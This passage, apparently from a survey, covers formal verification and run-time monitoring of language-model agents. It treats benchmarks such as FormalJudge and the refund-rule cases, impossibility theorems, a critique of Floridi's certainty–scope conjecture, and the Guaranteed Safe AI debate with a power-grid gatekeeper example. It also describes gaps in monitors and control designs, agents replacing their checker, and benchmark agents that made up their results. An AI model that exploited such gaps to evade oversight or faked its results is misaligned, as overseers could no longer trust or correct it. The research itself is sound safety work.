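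Agent-C has the same limit, even though its rule language can express requirements about later calls. If the agent stops work with a file still open, Agent-C records that the run ended in error but cannot close the file. Kamath and colleagues' theorem about complete runs covers only those that end without this error. The solver also checks only whether it is logically possible for the agent to close the file later, so it may answer yes when the tool for closing it has stopped working.

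Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later showed that monitors can enforce some properties beyond safety if they may also insert or suppress actions. At the refund desk, such a monitor could send a refusal to everyone still waiting at closing time. Every request would then get an answer, but some refusals would go to customers the airline owes money.

### Plans made up during the work

A general-purpose agent usually has no workflow graph. It chooses each call after reading the result of the previous one. Dantas and colleagues note that static checks work only on finite workflows specified in advance, while run-time checks cannot cover actions the agent has not yet generated.

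A verifier could still draw a graph for an agent that chooses its own steps, in which any tool may follow any other. This graph over-approximates the agent's behavior, but it is small enough to search. It contains a path from the start straight to a refund, so the agent fails the rule that it must identify people before paying them, as it would fail almost any rule about order. Adding a monitor removes the forbidden paths. A verifier can then prove, before the agent starts work, that it will never pay anyone before identifying them, whatever steps it chooses. The proof depends on the monitor being fixed in advance and on the payment tool being reachable only through it.

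Without a plan, however, no one can prove that the agent will finish its task or that individually acceptable calls will produce an acceptable result. Suppose the budget for the birthday trip is €2,000. The agent buys nonrefundable flights for €1,500, which a budget monitor allows. The cheapest hotel without stairs turns out to cost €700, so the monitor blocks the booking. This keeps the agent within budget but leaves the mother with flights and no hotel.

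A checker with the whole plan would have added the two prices and rejected the trip before the agent bought anything. But the agent could have written that plan only after looking up the hotel, so it helps to finish all the searches before buying anything. That works only if prices don't change and searches are free. Otherwise, the agent can plan a few steps, have them checked, carry them out and plan again, but each check then covers only the steps written so far. According to Dantas and colleagues, existing verified systems handle plans of about 5 to 30 actions, while realistic software tasks can take hundreds.

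### Checking the record

After a run, the checker has a full record of the agent's actions and their results, but much of it is ordinary text and a solver needs symbolic input. FormalJudge, a system by Zhou and colleagues, uses a language model to turn the text into symbols. The system breaks the user's request into small factual questions, such as what the flight cost. Ordinary code extracts the answers it can from structured data, and the language model answers the rest. The language model also writes the requirements in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and a solver determines whether the facts satisfy them.

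In one example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800 and adds that, if they fly, the hotel must start on the day they arrive. The agent books a flight for $450 that arrives on 16 March and a hotel for $300 from 15 March. The extracted facts satisfy the budget, since 450 + 300 = 750. They violate the rule about dates, which the system writes as

has_flight → check-in ≥ arrival

because 15 March is before 16 March. A person skimming the bookings could easily miss that. But the formula is not what the user asked for, since it would also accept a hotel that starts on 18 March and leaves the traveller without a room for two nights. The solver would prove that such a trip is fine.

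Zhou and colleagues tested FormalJudge on three benchmarks with seven agent models, using Claude Opus 4.5 to extract the facts. They report an average improvement of 16.6% over asking the same model directly for a verdict. In their detailed results, the gains average 17.7 percentage points and vary widely. The gain was about 28 points in detecting agents that had made up their results, but under 9 on a benchmark of everyday errands such as ordering food and booking travel. On that benchmark, FormalJudge gave the correct verdict between 64% and 82% of the time, depending on the agent. These scores are useful, but far from the "mathematical guarantees" promised in the paper's abstract. The solver's reasoning is exact, and Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to how the language model translates the request and extracts the facts.

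A verdict counted as correct here if it matched the majority vote of three frontier models, so no person confirmed the verdicts. One of the three was Claude Opus 4.5 itself, but its vote probably does not explain the improvement, because the same model had the same advantage when it gave a direct verdict.

It is also unclear how much the formal proof contributes. FormalJudge beat a version in which the language model wrote and ran checking scripts in Python, and Zhou and colleagues attribute this to Dafny's ability to prove a property for all inputs. But the record of a finished run contains only one set of facts, and an ordinary program can compare 750 with 800 as reliably as a theorem prover can. The division into small questions may explain more of the gain.

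A checker does not need a language model if people write the requirements for each task in advance. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 656 such cases in *From Evidence to Action*. In one case, a customer asks for a refund of a duplicate charge. The agent may refund charge C2 only after establishing that C2 is a duplicate, that the customer is eligible and what the amount is. Looking up charge C1 does not count, even if it shows the same amount. A program replays the record and checks that, before each action, the agent had obtained every required fact from a valid source. An agent that guesses correctly therefore fails, though it would pass a comparison of final databases like the one in *τ-bench*. An agent that refuses a request without looking into it also fails.

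Lin and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and agent software. The best, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 67.2% of the cases. It was right 97.7% of the time when it only had to decide whether to allow a proposed action, but it passed 60% to 66% of cases, depending on the type of task, when it had to investigate and act by itself. Agents often stopped investigating too early or acted before they had the facts, but once they had them, they usually carried out a single action correctly. A benchmark that only tests how well models judge proposed actions would therefore make these agents look much more reliable than they are.

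### Safe actions and completed tasks

A monitor protects people from certain actions, but the user also wants the task done. In *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a verifier blocked up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but in most settings the agents completed under 5% of tasks safely. The study used two small open-weight models, with 9 and 20 billion parameters, and nobody has independently replicated it. The verifier was a language model, not a formal checker, and after three rejected attempts the system let the last one through. The 94% refers to actions in the paper's abstract but to episodes in its introduction.

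Kamath and colleagues found the opposite on the same benchmark, where agents usually completed slightly more tasks under Agent-C. Stronger models may explain part of the difference, but the small Qwen models also improved under Agent-C. The type of feedback probably matters too. Neither study tested the other's models with its own checker, so the cause is still unknown. Both results support measuring safe completion directly instead of only counting blocked actions.

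Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in language-model agents. None offered a method that was sound, complete and able to handle large tasks while also preserving the intended meaning of its formulas and the agent's usefulness. Static checkers such as the one in *Agentproof* are sound for the graph they are given, which must be fixed. Run-time monitors can preserve usefulness, but look only one or a few steps ahead. Language models can judge almost anything, but with no guarantee of soundness.

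The evidence for more specific claims is weak. Dantas and colleagues rated nine main claims on GRADE, a scale medical reviewers use to rate how certain a finding is. Two claims were rated "moderate", one level below the top rating of "high". The other seven got the lowest rating, "very low", which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. Each of these seven is based on one or two studies in narrow settings.

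When three of the review's authors repeated the search in September 2026, they found ten studies that met the criteria and had been available at the time of the original search, but were missing from the 38. They disclosed these studies but did not add them to the analysis, so the conclusion that no approach has all five properties does not cover them.

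## Impossibility results and the conjectured trade-off between certainty and scope

Dantas and colleagues looked for five properties in methods of checking agents and found no method that had all five. Better tools might one day combine them, unless doing so is mathematically impossible. Several theorems and one conjecture seem to rule out something similar, but each has premises that a designer may be able to avoid.

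### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that if a property concerns what programs do, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no procedure can decide for every program whether that program has it. "Never pays an unidentified customer" is such a property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as "contains the word *refund*", which a text search can decide.

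The proof is short. Suppose somebody has a procedure D that always stops and correctly reports whether a program obeys the refund rule. A programmer can then write a program called Contrary, using a standard trick that gives a program access to its own code:

1. Contrary runs D on Contrary's code.
2. If D outputs "obeys", Contrary refunds a ticket to a stranger.
3. If D outputs "disobeys", Contrary stops without refunding anything.

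D is wrong about Contrary in both cases, so D cannot exist. The same proof works for any other property of this kind if Contrary imitates a program that lacks the property when D outputs "has it", and one that has the property otherwise.

The theorem therefore rules out a checker that is never wrong and gives a verdict on every program. This is why automatic tools make the compromises that Cousot described. A language model can give a quick verdict on anything, but it will sometimes be wrong. Most formal tools accept only programs that obey the rule, but they sometimes report "unknown" or reject a harmless program.

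(Real computers have finite memory, so a large enough checker could in principle go through all their states. As the chip with 500 one-bit cells showed, this is no help in practice.)

### Jilk's version for agents

*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) applies Rice's theorem to agents. In Jilk's model, an agent repeatedly acts and receives an input from its environment. A behavioural standard is a set of acceptable histories of actions and inputs. Jilk assumes that the standard rejects some histories, and that an agent whose history is acceptable so far can always keep it acceptable. He concludes that no procedure can decide, for every agent, whether it always meets the standard.

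Jilk's second assumption is too weak as stated. It requires that, for every possible next input, some action keeps the history acceptable, but the agent has to act before it sees the input. Suppose the standard is that the agent must correctly call each coin toss in advance. This standard satisfies the assumption, because there is a right call for either result. But no agent can be certain to meet it, so a procedure that outputs "no" for every agent is always correct, and the theorem fails. To fix this, it is enough to assume instead that at least one program meets the standard and at least one does not. The refund rule qualifies, since a desk that never pays obeys it and a desk that pays everyone doesn't.

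As Jilk points out, even the repaired theorem does not rule out proofs about a particular agent. It also does not rule out what he calls a "deontological governor", a run-time monitor that receives the history and the agent's next proposed action, and replaces the action if it would break the standard. Jilk expects the governor to be fairly easy to build and verify, and it needs no new proof when the agent learns or its developers change the agent's code.

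However, the governor needs a standard that a program can decide, and Jilk argues that some sensible standards are undecidable. For example, if an agent may write and launch other agents, a good standard would allow it to launch only agents that also meet the standard. To apply that rule to an arbitrary new program, the governor would have to determine whether the program meets the standard, which is undecidable by Rice's theorem.

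### Systems designed to be verified

Steve Omohundro and others who hope for provably safe AI reply that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary programs, because they can use only systems they designed to be verifiable. Jilk mentions an earlier example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which chip designers prove properties of their processors even though no procedure could do so for every possible design.

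This is a correct answer to Rice's theorem, but it leaves open how much designers give up by restricting themselves. In theory, they give up something. If a programming language in which every program always stops could express its own interpreter, a programmer could use that interpreter to write a program that takes the text of any program *p*, runs *p* on that text, and adds 1 to the result. Run on its own text, this program would have to output a number one greater than its output, which is impossible. So any such language leaves out some computations that always stop, including its own interpreter.

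This loss hardly matters to an airline, because a designer can make any agent stop after a trillion steps without affecting customers. A more common problem is that checkers reject harmless programs. The Rust compiler, for example, rejects some programs that would never make a memory error, and programmers either rewrite them or mark the offending part as "unsafe" and take responsibility for it.

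How much generality an AI agent loses depends on how much of it the designer wants to verify. Nobody has built a fully verifiable agent with the abilities of a current language model. Verifying only a monitor around the language model sacrifices much less generality. Agents under Agent-C completed about as many tasks as before, or slightly more, so the monitor did not make them less general. But the guarantee covers only the rules that the monitor enforces. For example, an airline could have proof that its agent follows the refund rules, but no proof about anything else the agent discusses.

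The same approach can handle agents that launch other agents. The monitor can demand a proof that a new program meets the standard, and have a small checker verify the proof, instead of deciding the question itself. This is an old idea called proof-carrying code. The monitor will reject some harmless programs for which no one found a proof, so it loses completeness but not soundness. Another problem arises if an agent may also replace the checker. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent proof system of the usual strength cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent cannot use its own system to show that everything the system proves is true. Jilk cites work on this problem by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, and says that the proposed solutions all limit what the agent or its successors can do. People can avoid the problem by forbidding agents to change the checker.

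Jilk's main practical objection was labour. Chip designers can work from a stable specification because people have built processors before, but developers of general AI would keep changing both the design and the specification, and each change would need a new proof. The proofs of 2026 weaken this objection, because if AI systems can verify a cryptographic library in half a day, they can do it again after every change. The specification problem remains, since nobody has a stable account of what a general-purpose agent should do.

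### Safe, trusted and general

A checker that may output "don't know" escapes Rice's theorem. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, show that such a checker still has to miss some answers that people can prove. Their three main terms have narrow meanings:

- A system is **safe** if it never makes a false claim. It may decline to answer.
- A system is **trusted** if people assume that it is safe.
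- A system is an **AGI** if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

They prove that no system can be all three. In the simplest case, a system A takes a program, always stops, and outputs "halts on every input", "does not" or "don't know". They give A a program similar to Contrary, which runs A on its own code, loops forever if A outputs "halts on every input", and otherwise stops at once.

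1. If A outputs "halts", the program loops forever, so A has made a false claim. A safe system never does this.
2. A must therefore output something else, and the program stops. "Does not" would now be false, so a safe system can output only "don't know".
3. Anyone who trusts A can follow steps 1 and 2 and conclude that the program halts. That person has solved a problem that A cannot solve.

The full proof also covers systems that sometimes run forever or make random choices. The new program then takes as input another program and a *trace*, a step-by-step record of a supposed run of A on that other program. Checking a trace always takes finite time, even if running A might not. If the trace is valid and ends with A's verdict that the other program halts, the new program runs the other program and alters its output. If A could ever output "halts" for the new program, a trace of that run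 would exist. Given its own code and that trace, the new program would have to produce an output different from its own, which is impossible.

The result also does not depend on programs that run forever. For any time limit T, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program with a short proof that it does not stop within T steps. A safe system must output "don't know" about this program unless the system runs for almost T steps.

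A revised version, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, appeared at the conference FORC in 2026. It replaces "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning". The new terms fit the theorem better. For example, a system that only states truths could still be unsafe, because it could help somebody build a weapon. The new version also extends the result from halting to other behaviour, such as whether a program ever enters a state defined as harmful. This extension assumes that A always stops and does not itself cause that behaviour.

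Allowing a small error rate would not obviously help. Panigrahy and Sharan call a randomized system calibrated if it either always abstains on a program or outputs "halts" with a probability within 0.25 of the program's actual probability of halting. They construct a program that halts at least 99% of the time, but on which a calibrated system that always stops must always abstain.

The theorem is correct, but it does not show that people reason better than machines. People prove that if A is safe, the program halts, and an AI system that writes proofs could prove that too. People who trust A then assume it is safe and conclude that the program halts. If A drew the same conclusion, its answer would make the program loop. A second AI system designed to assume that A is safe could give the right answer, as a person can.

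The same argument applies to people, as the sentence "Ana will never assert this sentence" shows. If Ana asserts it, it is false. If she never says anything false, she never asserts it, so it is true, and everyone who trusts her can say so except Ana. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that people are exempt. They distinguish their result from John Lucas and Roger Penrose's argument that Gödel's theorem shows human minds can do what no machine can, and they note the standard objection that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound.

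The effect on practical generality depends on how often such problems come up. An airline might ask a language model to check software that calls the same model. But the impossibility argument requires software that does the opposite of whatever the model predicts, and hardly anyone writes such code by accident. An attacker who wrote it on purpose would only make the model abstain. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that a safe and trusted system might solve a vast number of useful problems, but speculate that self-referential calls may become less implausible as systems become more general. They add that an improved system could solve the problem built for its predecessor, but someone could then build a new one for the improved system.

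The theorem sounds dramatic because Panigrahy and Sharan define AGI so that failure on a single problem disqualifies a system. A human mathematician who never guessed would fail too, since other people can prove things that she cannot. Panigrahy and Sharan defend the definition by analogy, arguing that a chess program lacks something people have if it fails on a position that most players can easily solve. But the theorem uses a problem built from the system's own workings so that its answer would be wrong, and chess positions are not composed that way.

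### Goals that an agent cannot learn with a guarantee

An agent in an unfamiliar setting also has to learn what its actions do. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) asked when experience can guarantee that an agent has learned to satisfy a formula in linear temporal logic. The environment has finitely many states and unknown transition probabilities. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent should find a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The amount of experience it needs may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

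They proved that this is possible in every such environment if and only if the formula is *finitary*, meaning some fixed number of steps is always enough to settle whether a run satisfies it. For example, "The light is on for the first two steps" is finitary, but "The agent eventually reaches the goal" is not, because a run that has not yet reached the goal may still do so.

Their central example has two actions and two possible environments. From the starting state, one action leads to the goal with probability *p* and the other leads to a dead end with probability *p*. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent can try again. The second environment is the same with the actions swapped. The right action reaches the goal with certainty in the long run, and the wrong one never does. But until the agent has seen one of the rare transitions, it can only guess which action is which. To be right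 with probability at least 1 − δ in both environments, it needs at least

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − *p*)

tries. For 95% confidence, that is 22 tries if *p* is 0.1, 2,302 if *p* is 0.001, and about 2.3 million if *p* is one in a million. An agent that does not know *p* can never tell whether it has tried often enough.

A time limit removes the problem. If the run lasts only 100 steps and *p* is one in a million, even the right action reaches the goal with probability at most 0.0001. The agent still doesn't know which action is better, but the choice makes almost no difference.

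"Never enter the dead end" is just as hard to learn, although it is a safety property and a monitor can detect the violation at once. A monitor that enforces the refund rule does not have to discover the danger by experience, because people have already specified which action to block, but a learning agent may have no such warning. The general theorem holds even if the agent can try any action in any state any number of times, so a simulator that only lets it sample outcomes would not provide the guarantee either.

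Yang and colleagues also tested existing learning algorithms, which needed more and more experience as *p* fell from 0.1 to 0.001. They describe four ways out. A designer can:

- use a finitary goal;
- accept an algorithm that reports whatever accuracy it achieved, which may be none;
- supply knowledge about the environment, such as the smallest probability of any transition; or
- change the meaning of the formula, for example by giving less weight to later events.

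Later work has followed the third route. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) describes an algorithm that needs an amount of experience polynomial in the usual quantities and one more, the "ε-recurrence time". This is roughly how long a finite run must be to reflect the environment's long-run behaviour. The result is compatible with the impossibility result because a new environment's recurrence time may be unknown and can be arbitrarily long.

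The theorem matters little for most errands. The birthday trip has a date, and the desk can promise an answer within a fixed number of steps. But a promise about every future customer is not finitary, because the first failure could come at any time. The airline could limit the promise to the next thousand conversations, or rely on a rule that people already know how to enforce.

### Floridi's conjecture

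These theorems each concern a particular kind of question. In *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope* (2025), the philosopher Luciano Floridi proposes a limit on AI in general. He starts by contrasting a calculator, which is always right but does only arithmetic, with a language model, which accepts almost any text but makes mistakes. He suspects that no design can escape this trade-off, and he tries to state it as a formula.

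Let a system M turn each input *x* from a set I into an output from a set O, and let Spec(*x*) be the correct output. Floridi defines:

- **Certainty**, C(M), as 1 minus the system's probability of error on its worst input. A system that is right on every input has certainty 1.
- **Scope**, S(M), as K(I) + K(O), where K is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a description of the set.

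The conjecture is that a single constant *k* exists such that, for every "sufficiently expressive" system,

C(M) × S(M) ≤ *k*

Floridi adds in a footnote that *k* is positive but less than 1. If so, a system with perfect certainty would have a scope below 1.

Floridi's bound conflicts with his own example of a verified calculator. In the usual version of Kolmogorov complexity, every description takes at least one bit, so the input and output sets together take at least two. A verified calculator has certainty 1, so the product of its certainty and scope is at least 2, which is more than *k*. Floridi could reply that a calculator is not "sufficiently expressive", a phrase he uses to exclude trivial devices but does not define precisely. Even then, the bound implies that every system it covers has a certainty below one half. If describing the inputs and outputs takes 200 bits, certainty must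 be below 0.005, so the system would be wrong more than 99.5% of the time on its worst input.

A larger *k* would not fix the conjecture, because Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of a set's shortest description, not the set's breadth, and some enormous sets have very short descriptions.

| System | Possible inputs | Shortest description of the inputs | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| verified sorting program | every list of up to a million 64-bit integers | short | 1 |
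| lookup table | 1,000 random ticket codes of 100 bits each | about 91,000 bits | 1 |
| language model | every text of up to a million characters | short | below 1 |

The sorting program accepts more inputs than anyone could list, but its scope is small by Floridi's measure. Removing the size limits would make the set of inputs infinite and its description even shorter. The table handles only 1,000 inputs, each with a "yes" or "no", but its scope is huge because the codes are random and can't be described more briefly than by listing them. An engineer can check all 1,000 entries and be certain of them. Adding more codes can raise the scope above any constant while certainty remains 1. Floridi expects the language model to have a very large scope, but it can accept any text, and that set takes only one line to describe.

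Immediato (2025) gives a similar formal disproof in *No Universal Hyperbola*, assuming finite input and output sets. He covers two versions of Kolmogorov complexity. For the version in which no valid program is the beginning of another, he derives the two-bit minimum and the contradiction with *k* < 1. For the plain version, he chooses an output set with a very long description and a system that is correct by construction, so that the product exceeds *k*. This system need not use most of its outputs, so its scope may be only nominal. The lookup table avoids that weakness because it uses every input and both outputs. Immediato's paper is a preprint, but the proofs are short enough for a reader to check.

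Five months earlier, Immediato (2025) had criticised the conjecture in *Epistemic Trade-Off* as unusable, because no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so engineers could not calculate a real system's scope. He also wrote that nobody could prove or disprove the conjecture, a claim his later paper refutes. People can often prove that a quantity is above some limit even when they cannot compute it exactly.

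Floridi has revised the formula before. The earlier article gives it as 1 − C(M) × S(M) ≥ *k*, which sets the same kind of limit with a different constant. Floridi later acknowledged errors that Alberto Messina had found in the formalisation, and reported Messina's suggestion to measure scope by Shannon information, which depends on how many inputs are likely and how evenly their probabilities are spread. This would measure breadth better, but it would also make the sorting program an even clearer counterexample. A random list of a million 64-bit integers carries 64 million bits of information, and the program sorts every such list correctly.

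Floridi describes certainty as a provable bound on the error rate, but his formula contains only the error rate. A program can be right on every input without anyone being able to prove it, which Panigrahy and Sharan treat as the difference between accuracy and trust. The formula also counts "don't know" as an error unless it is the specified answer.

The formula for certainty also assumes that every input has exactly one correct output. This holds for sorting a list of numbers, but a request for a birthday trip may have several good answers, and the formula would count all but one of them as mistakes. If nobody can say which trips are good, Spec(*x*) does not exist and certainty is undefined, as it is for many of the open-ended tasks that motivated the conjecture.

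Some weaker claims still hold. A deterministic system with certainty 1 computes exactly the function Spec, so its program cannot be shorter than the shortest program for that function. The limit therefore depends on the complexity of the rule that connects inputs to outputs, not the complexity of the input and output sets. Sorting has a short rule that people can write down, so a sorting program can be both broad in scope and certain. Deciding whether an image shows a pedestrian probably needs a very long rule, and nobody has written one that could be used to verify a program.

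Some questions always have a correct answer, but no program can find it in every case. By Rice's theorem, whether a given program always obeys the refund rule is one such question. A system that must answer it yes or no cannot achieve a certainty above one half, which it could match by tossing a coin. If its chance of error were below some fixed limit under one half on every input, another program could work out which answer was more likely and always be right, which Rice's theorem rules out. The set of all programs has a short description, so certainty is low here even though Floridi's measure of scope is small.

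Most of the practical advice Floridi draws from the conjecture does not depend on the formula. He recommends a verified core for critical functions, surrounded by learned components that handle messy inputs. Engineers have reason to follow that advice given what they can currently specify and prove. He also argues that regulators who demand perfect correctness in an open domain bear the burden of showing that it is possible. They may well be asking for too much, but the published inequality is not evidence of that. A regulator would learn more by asking whether anyone can state what correctness means for the task and, if so, whether anyone has a proof.

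## The proposal to guarantee safety with a world model, and the dispute over it

Agent-C can guarantee that a language model obeys a refund rule because the rule concerns tool calls, which a program can inspect. In 2024, Dalrymple and 16 colleagues proposed guarantees for much more powerful AI systems, covering the systems' effects on the world. They call this family of approaches *Guaranteed Safe AI*. One of them, Nora Ammann, has since defended it against critics and now directs a British government research programme built on the same idea.

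### The definition and its levels

An AI system is guaranteed safe, by their definition, if a world model, a specification and a verifier together provide a quantitative safety guarantee for it, under three conditions:

- The specification expresses how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier guarantees that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, for instance with a proof or a limit on the probability of failure.
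- The world model includes every future effect of the system and its environment that matters to the specification, and over-approximates those effects where feasible.

The last condition goes well beyond ordinary program verification. A contract for the refund tool relates its inputs to its outputs, but Dalrymple and colleagues want to relate an output to its consequences, such as whether someone gets hurt.

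They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none; training data contains the assumptions | none | no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | a trained black-box simulator | the impressions of human judges | improvised tests |
| 2 | a learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | a standard set of tests |
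| 3 | causal models that experts have fully audited | hand-written rules for limited properties | randomised tests from a template |
| 4 | models proved to be sound abstractions of physics | logic in which neural networks define some concepts | automated search for failures |
| 5 | none; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts that people have audited | the same search, guided by the system's internal states |
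| 6 | | hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | everything people might want, in every context | the same, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | the same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | a sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

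The top level for world models uses no model, because some properties, such as whether a sorting program's output is in order, do not depend on anything outside the computer. For verifiers, Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee. They do not require level 10, because a small program can check a proof that no person could read. One system can also mix levels, for example by using a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

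### One action on a power grid

Suppose a town gets its electricity from a wind farm, a hydroelectric plant and a line from the national grid. The line overheats if it carries more than 110 megawatts (MW). The town is using 130 MW. Wind supplies 30 MW and the hydroelectric plant supplies 40 MW, so the line carries the remaining 60 MW. An AI system is trying to save the plant's water for the evening.

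1. **Proposal:** The AI proposes to stop the hydro plant for 15 minutes. It cannot operate the plant itself, only send proposals to a separate system, the *gatekeeper*.
2. **World model:** For the next 15 minutes, the model allows any demand from 120 to 140 MW and any wind power from 20 to 40 MW.
3. **Specification:** The line never carries more than 110 MW, and every customer has power.
4. **Refusal:** With high demand, little wind and no hydro power, the line would carry 140 − 20 = 120 MW. The verifier rejects the proposal and returns this case to the AI.
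5. **Certificate:** The AI now proposes to run the plant at 10 MW. At worst, the line carries 140 − 20 − 10 = 110 MW. This calculation is the certificate, and a small program can check it.
6. **Execution:** The gatekeeper turns the plant down to 10 MW and keeps watching the meters. If the wind supplies less than 20 MW, an assumption of the model has failed, and a simpler controller takes over and turns the plant up again.

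If demand and wind had stayed as they were, the first proposal would have put only 100 MW on the line. The gatekeeper blocked an action that would probably have been harmless, which is the usual drawback of an over-approximation.

### Whether anyone can build a sound model

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs apply only to symbols, and that nobody can put enough of the physical world into symbols to guarantee what an AI system will do there. One of his examples is the Perseverance Mars rover, which landed in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out internal errors in the landing software, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. According to an analysis Dickson cites, even perfect software would remove only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

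Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, similarly objects that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches the world. He maintains a popular software-testing library and likes formal verification, but he would rather have safety researchers list the threats and examine each one directly. He adds that even a small language model has billions of weights, far more than verification tools can handle.

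Ammann largely agrees about the weights, but the proposal does not depend on analysing them. The gatekeeper checked the setting of 10 MW without using any information about how the AI chose it. She replies that the world model must be sound but need not be exact. The town's model gives only a range for demand, 120 to 140 MW, and a range can be correct when a precise forecast would be wrong.

Her reply is logically correct, but the vague claim still has to be true. If a fault disconnects the whole wind farm, wind power falls to zero, and with the hydro plant at 10 MW the line could have to carry 130 MW. Grid operators normally plan for the loss of any single large component. The town could do the same by allowing for wind power anywhere from 0 to 40 MW. The plant would then have to run at 30 MW or more, so the AI could reduce it by only 10 MW instead of 30. As designers include more hazards,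 the AI can do less, and in a complicated setting a sound model might permit nothing useful. In a later exchange with Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds dismissed the idea that anyone could build models that were both sound and informative enough to be useful.

Widening the ranges also doesn't help when the model omits a quantity, as the town's model omits voltage. In April 2025, rising voltages set off a cascade of disconnections that blacked out Spain and Portugal. Grid engineers do model voltage, but the verifier in this example would approve an action that started such a cascade.

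Dalrymple and colleagues want the guarantee to allow for errors in the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy that is safe in the model stays safe in reality for *n* steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose each step is a minute and ε is one in a million, so that the model fails about once every two years. The guarantee is then at least 99.86% for a day but only about 59% for a year. ε has to be estimated from experience with the grid, because no proof can supply it. A grid operator has decades of records to use, but they may be a poor guide once an AI system starts running the grid in new ways.

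Supporters of the proposal also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, this would show that people can model the world well enough to check it. This does not follow, because the AI needs to know only one way to cause harm, while a proof of safety has to cover every way. The AI's knowledge might also exist only in its weights, where nobody can audit it. Their stronger argument is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so an engineer who reads the town's model can notice that voltage is missing.

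The sharpest disagreement is about biology. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that machines that synthesise DNA should work only when given a proof that the product is safe for people. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that this would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson argues that it would require simulating the whole human body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

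Ammann replies that a much simpler test could rule out infection. A virus has to enter a cell to infect someone, so a verifier could check whether any of the virus's proteins can interact with any protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets it in. This test is an over-approximation, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies. But a proof would need a complete list of those surface proteins and a reliable prediction for every pairing of a viral protein with a surface protein. Ammann agrees that the wider system she envisions is beyond current capabilities. The test also covers only infection, and Dickson notes that DNA can cause harm in other ways.

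A rough probability would not be much use here. If a machine wrongly approved a dangerous order 1% of the time, independently on each attempt, someone who tried 300 times would have a 95% chance of getting at least one approved.

### Forbidden states

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is hard to define formally and that people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable proxy may track harm closely in normal conditions, but it can stop doing so when a powerful system optimises for it. This is an instance of *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

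Ammann answers that a safety specification does not have to capture everything people value. It can mark certain states as forbidden and leave the rest of the task to a separate goal. Engineers call this a *reach-avoid* problem, because the system must reach one set of states while avoiding another. In the town, the AI should have the reservoir full by evening without overloading a line.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that a specification for a whole system can also be easier to write than one for its parts. For example, the rule that a driverless car must keep its distance from every object can be written without defining a pedestrian.

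A power grid suits this approach because engineers have long had written limits for lines, voltages and frequencies. But those limits may only be proxies for safe operation. Suppose the line's 110 MW limit is based on years in which the line rarely carried more than 80 MW. An AI that saves as much water as it can may hold the line near 110 MW for weeks, and nobody knows how quickly the line wears out under that load.

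If a storm leaves the grid with too little power for everyone, somebody also has to decide whether the houses or the factory lose power first, and engineering cannot settle that. A formula can express either choice, but the residents may dispute it, which is why the definition calls for collective deliberation. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of the programme she directs, Ammann still lists combining people's conflicting preferences as an open challenge.

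### Backup controllers

A proof about the next minute requires much less knowledge of the future than a proof about the next year. Ammann describes a design that uses this, the *black-box simplex architecture*. It has an advanced controller, which nobody needs to trust, and a simple backup controller. Before each step, a verifier checks that it will leave the system in a *recoverable* state, one from which the backup can keep the system safe.

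Suppose the AI again proposes stopping the hydro plant, this time for one minute. The model now also specifies that the demand not met by wind, currently 100 MW, can rise by at most 4 MW a minute, and that the plant can raise its output by 5 MW a minute. With the plant off, the line carries at most 104 MW by the end of that minute. If the verifier cannot approve another step, the backup restarts the plant, whose output then rises faster than demand can. The line never carries more than 104 MW, so the verifier can approve the one-minute stop even though it rejected the 15-minute one.

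The backup needs only one rule, to turn the plant up, which is much easier to verify than an AI. But the proof depends on the new assumption that demand and wind change gradually. If the wind farm fails all at once, the line immediately has to carry 130 MW.

A series of recoverable steps can also end badly if "recoverable" is defined too narrowly. An AI that ran the plant hard all day could keep the line within its limit every minute and still empty the reservoir, leaving the backup without water in the evening. To prevent this, the definition must include the water level and a forecast of evening demand, which brings back some of the long-term modelling the design was meant to avoid.

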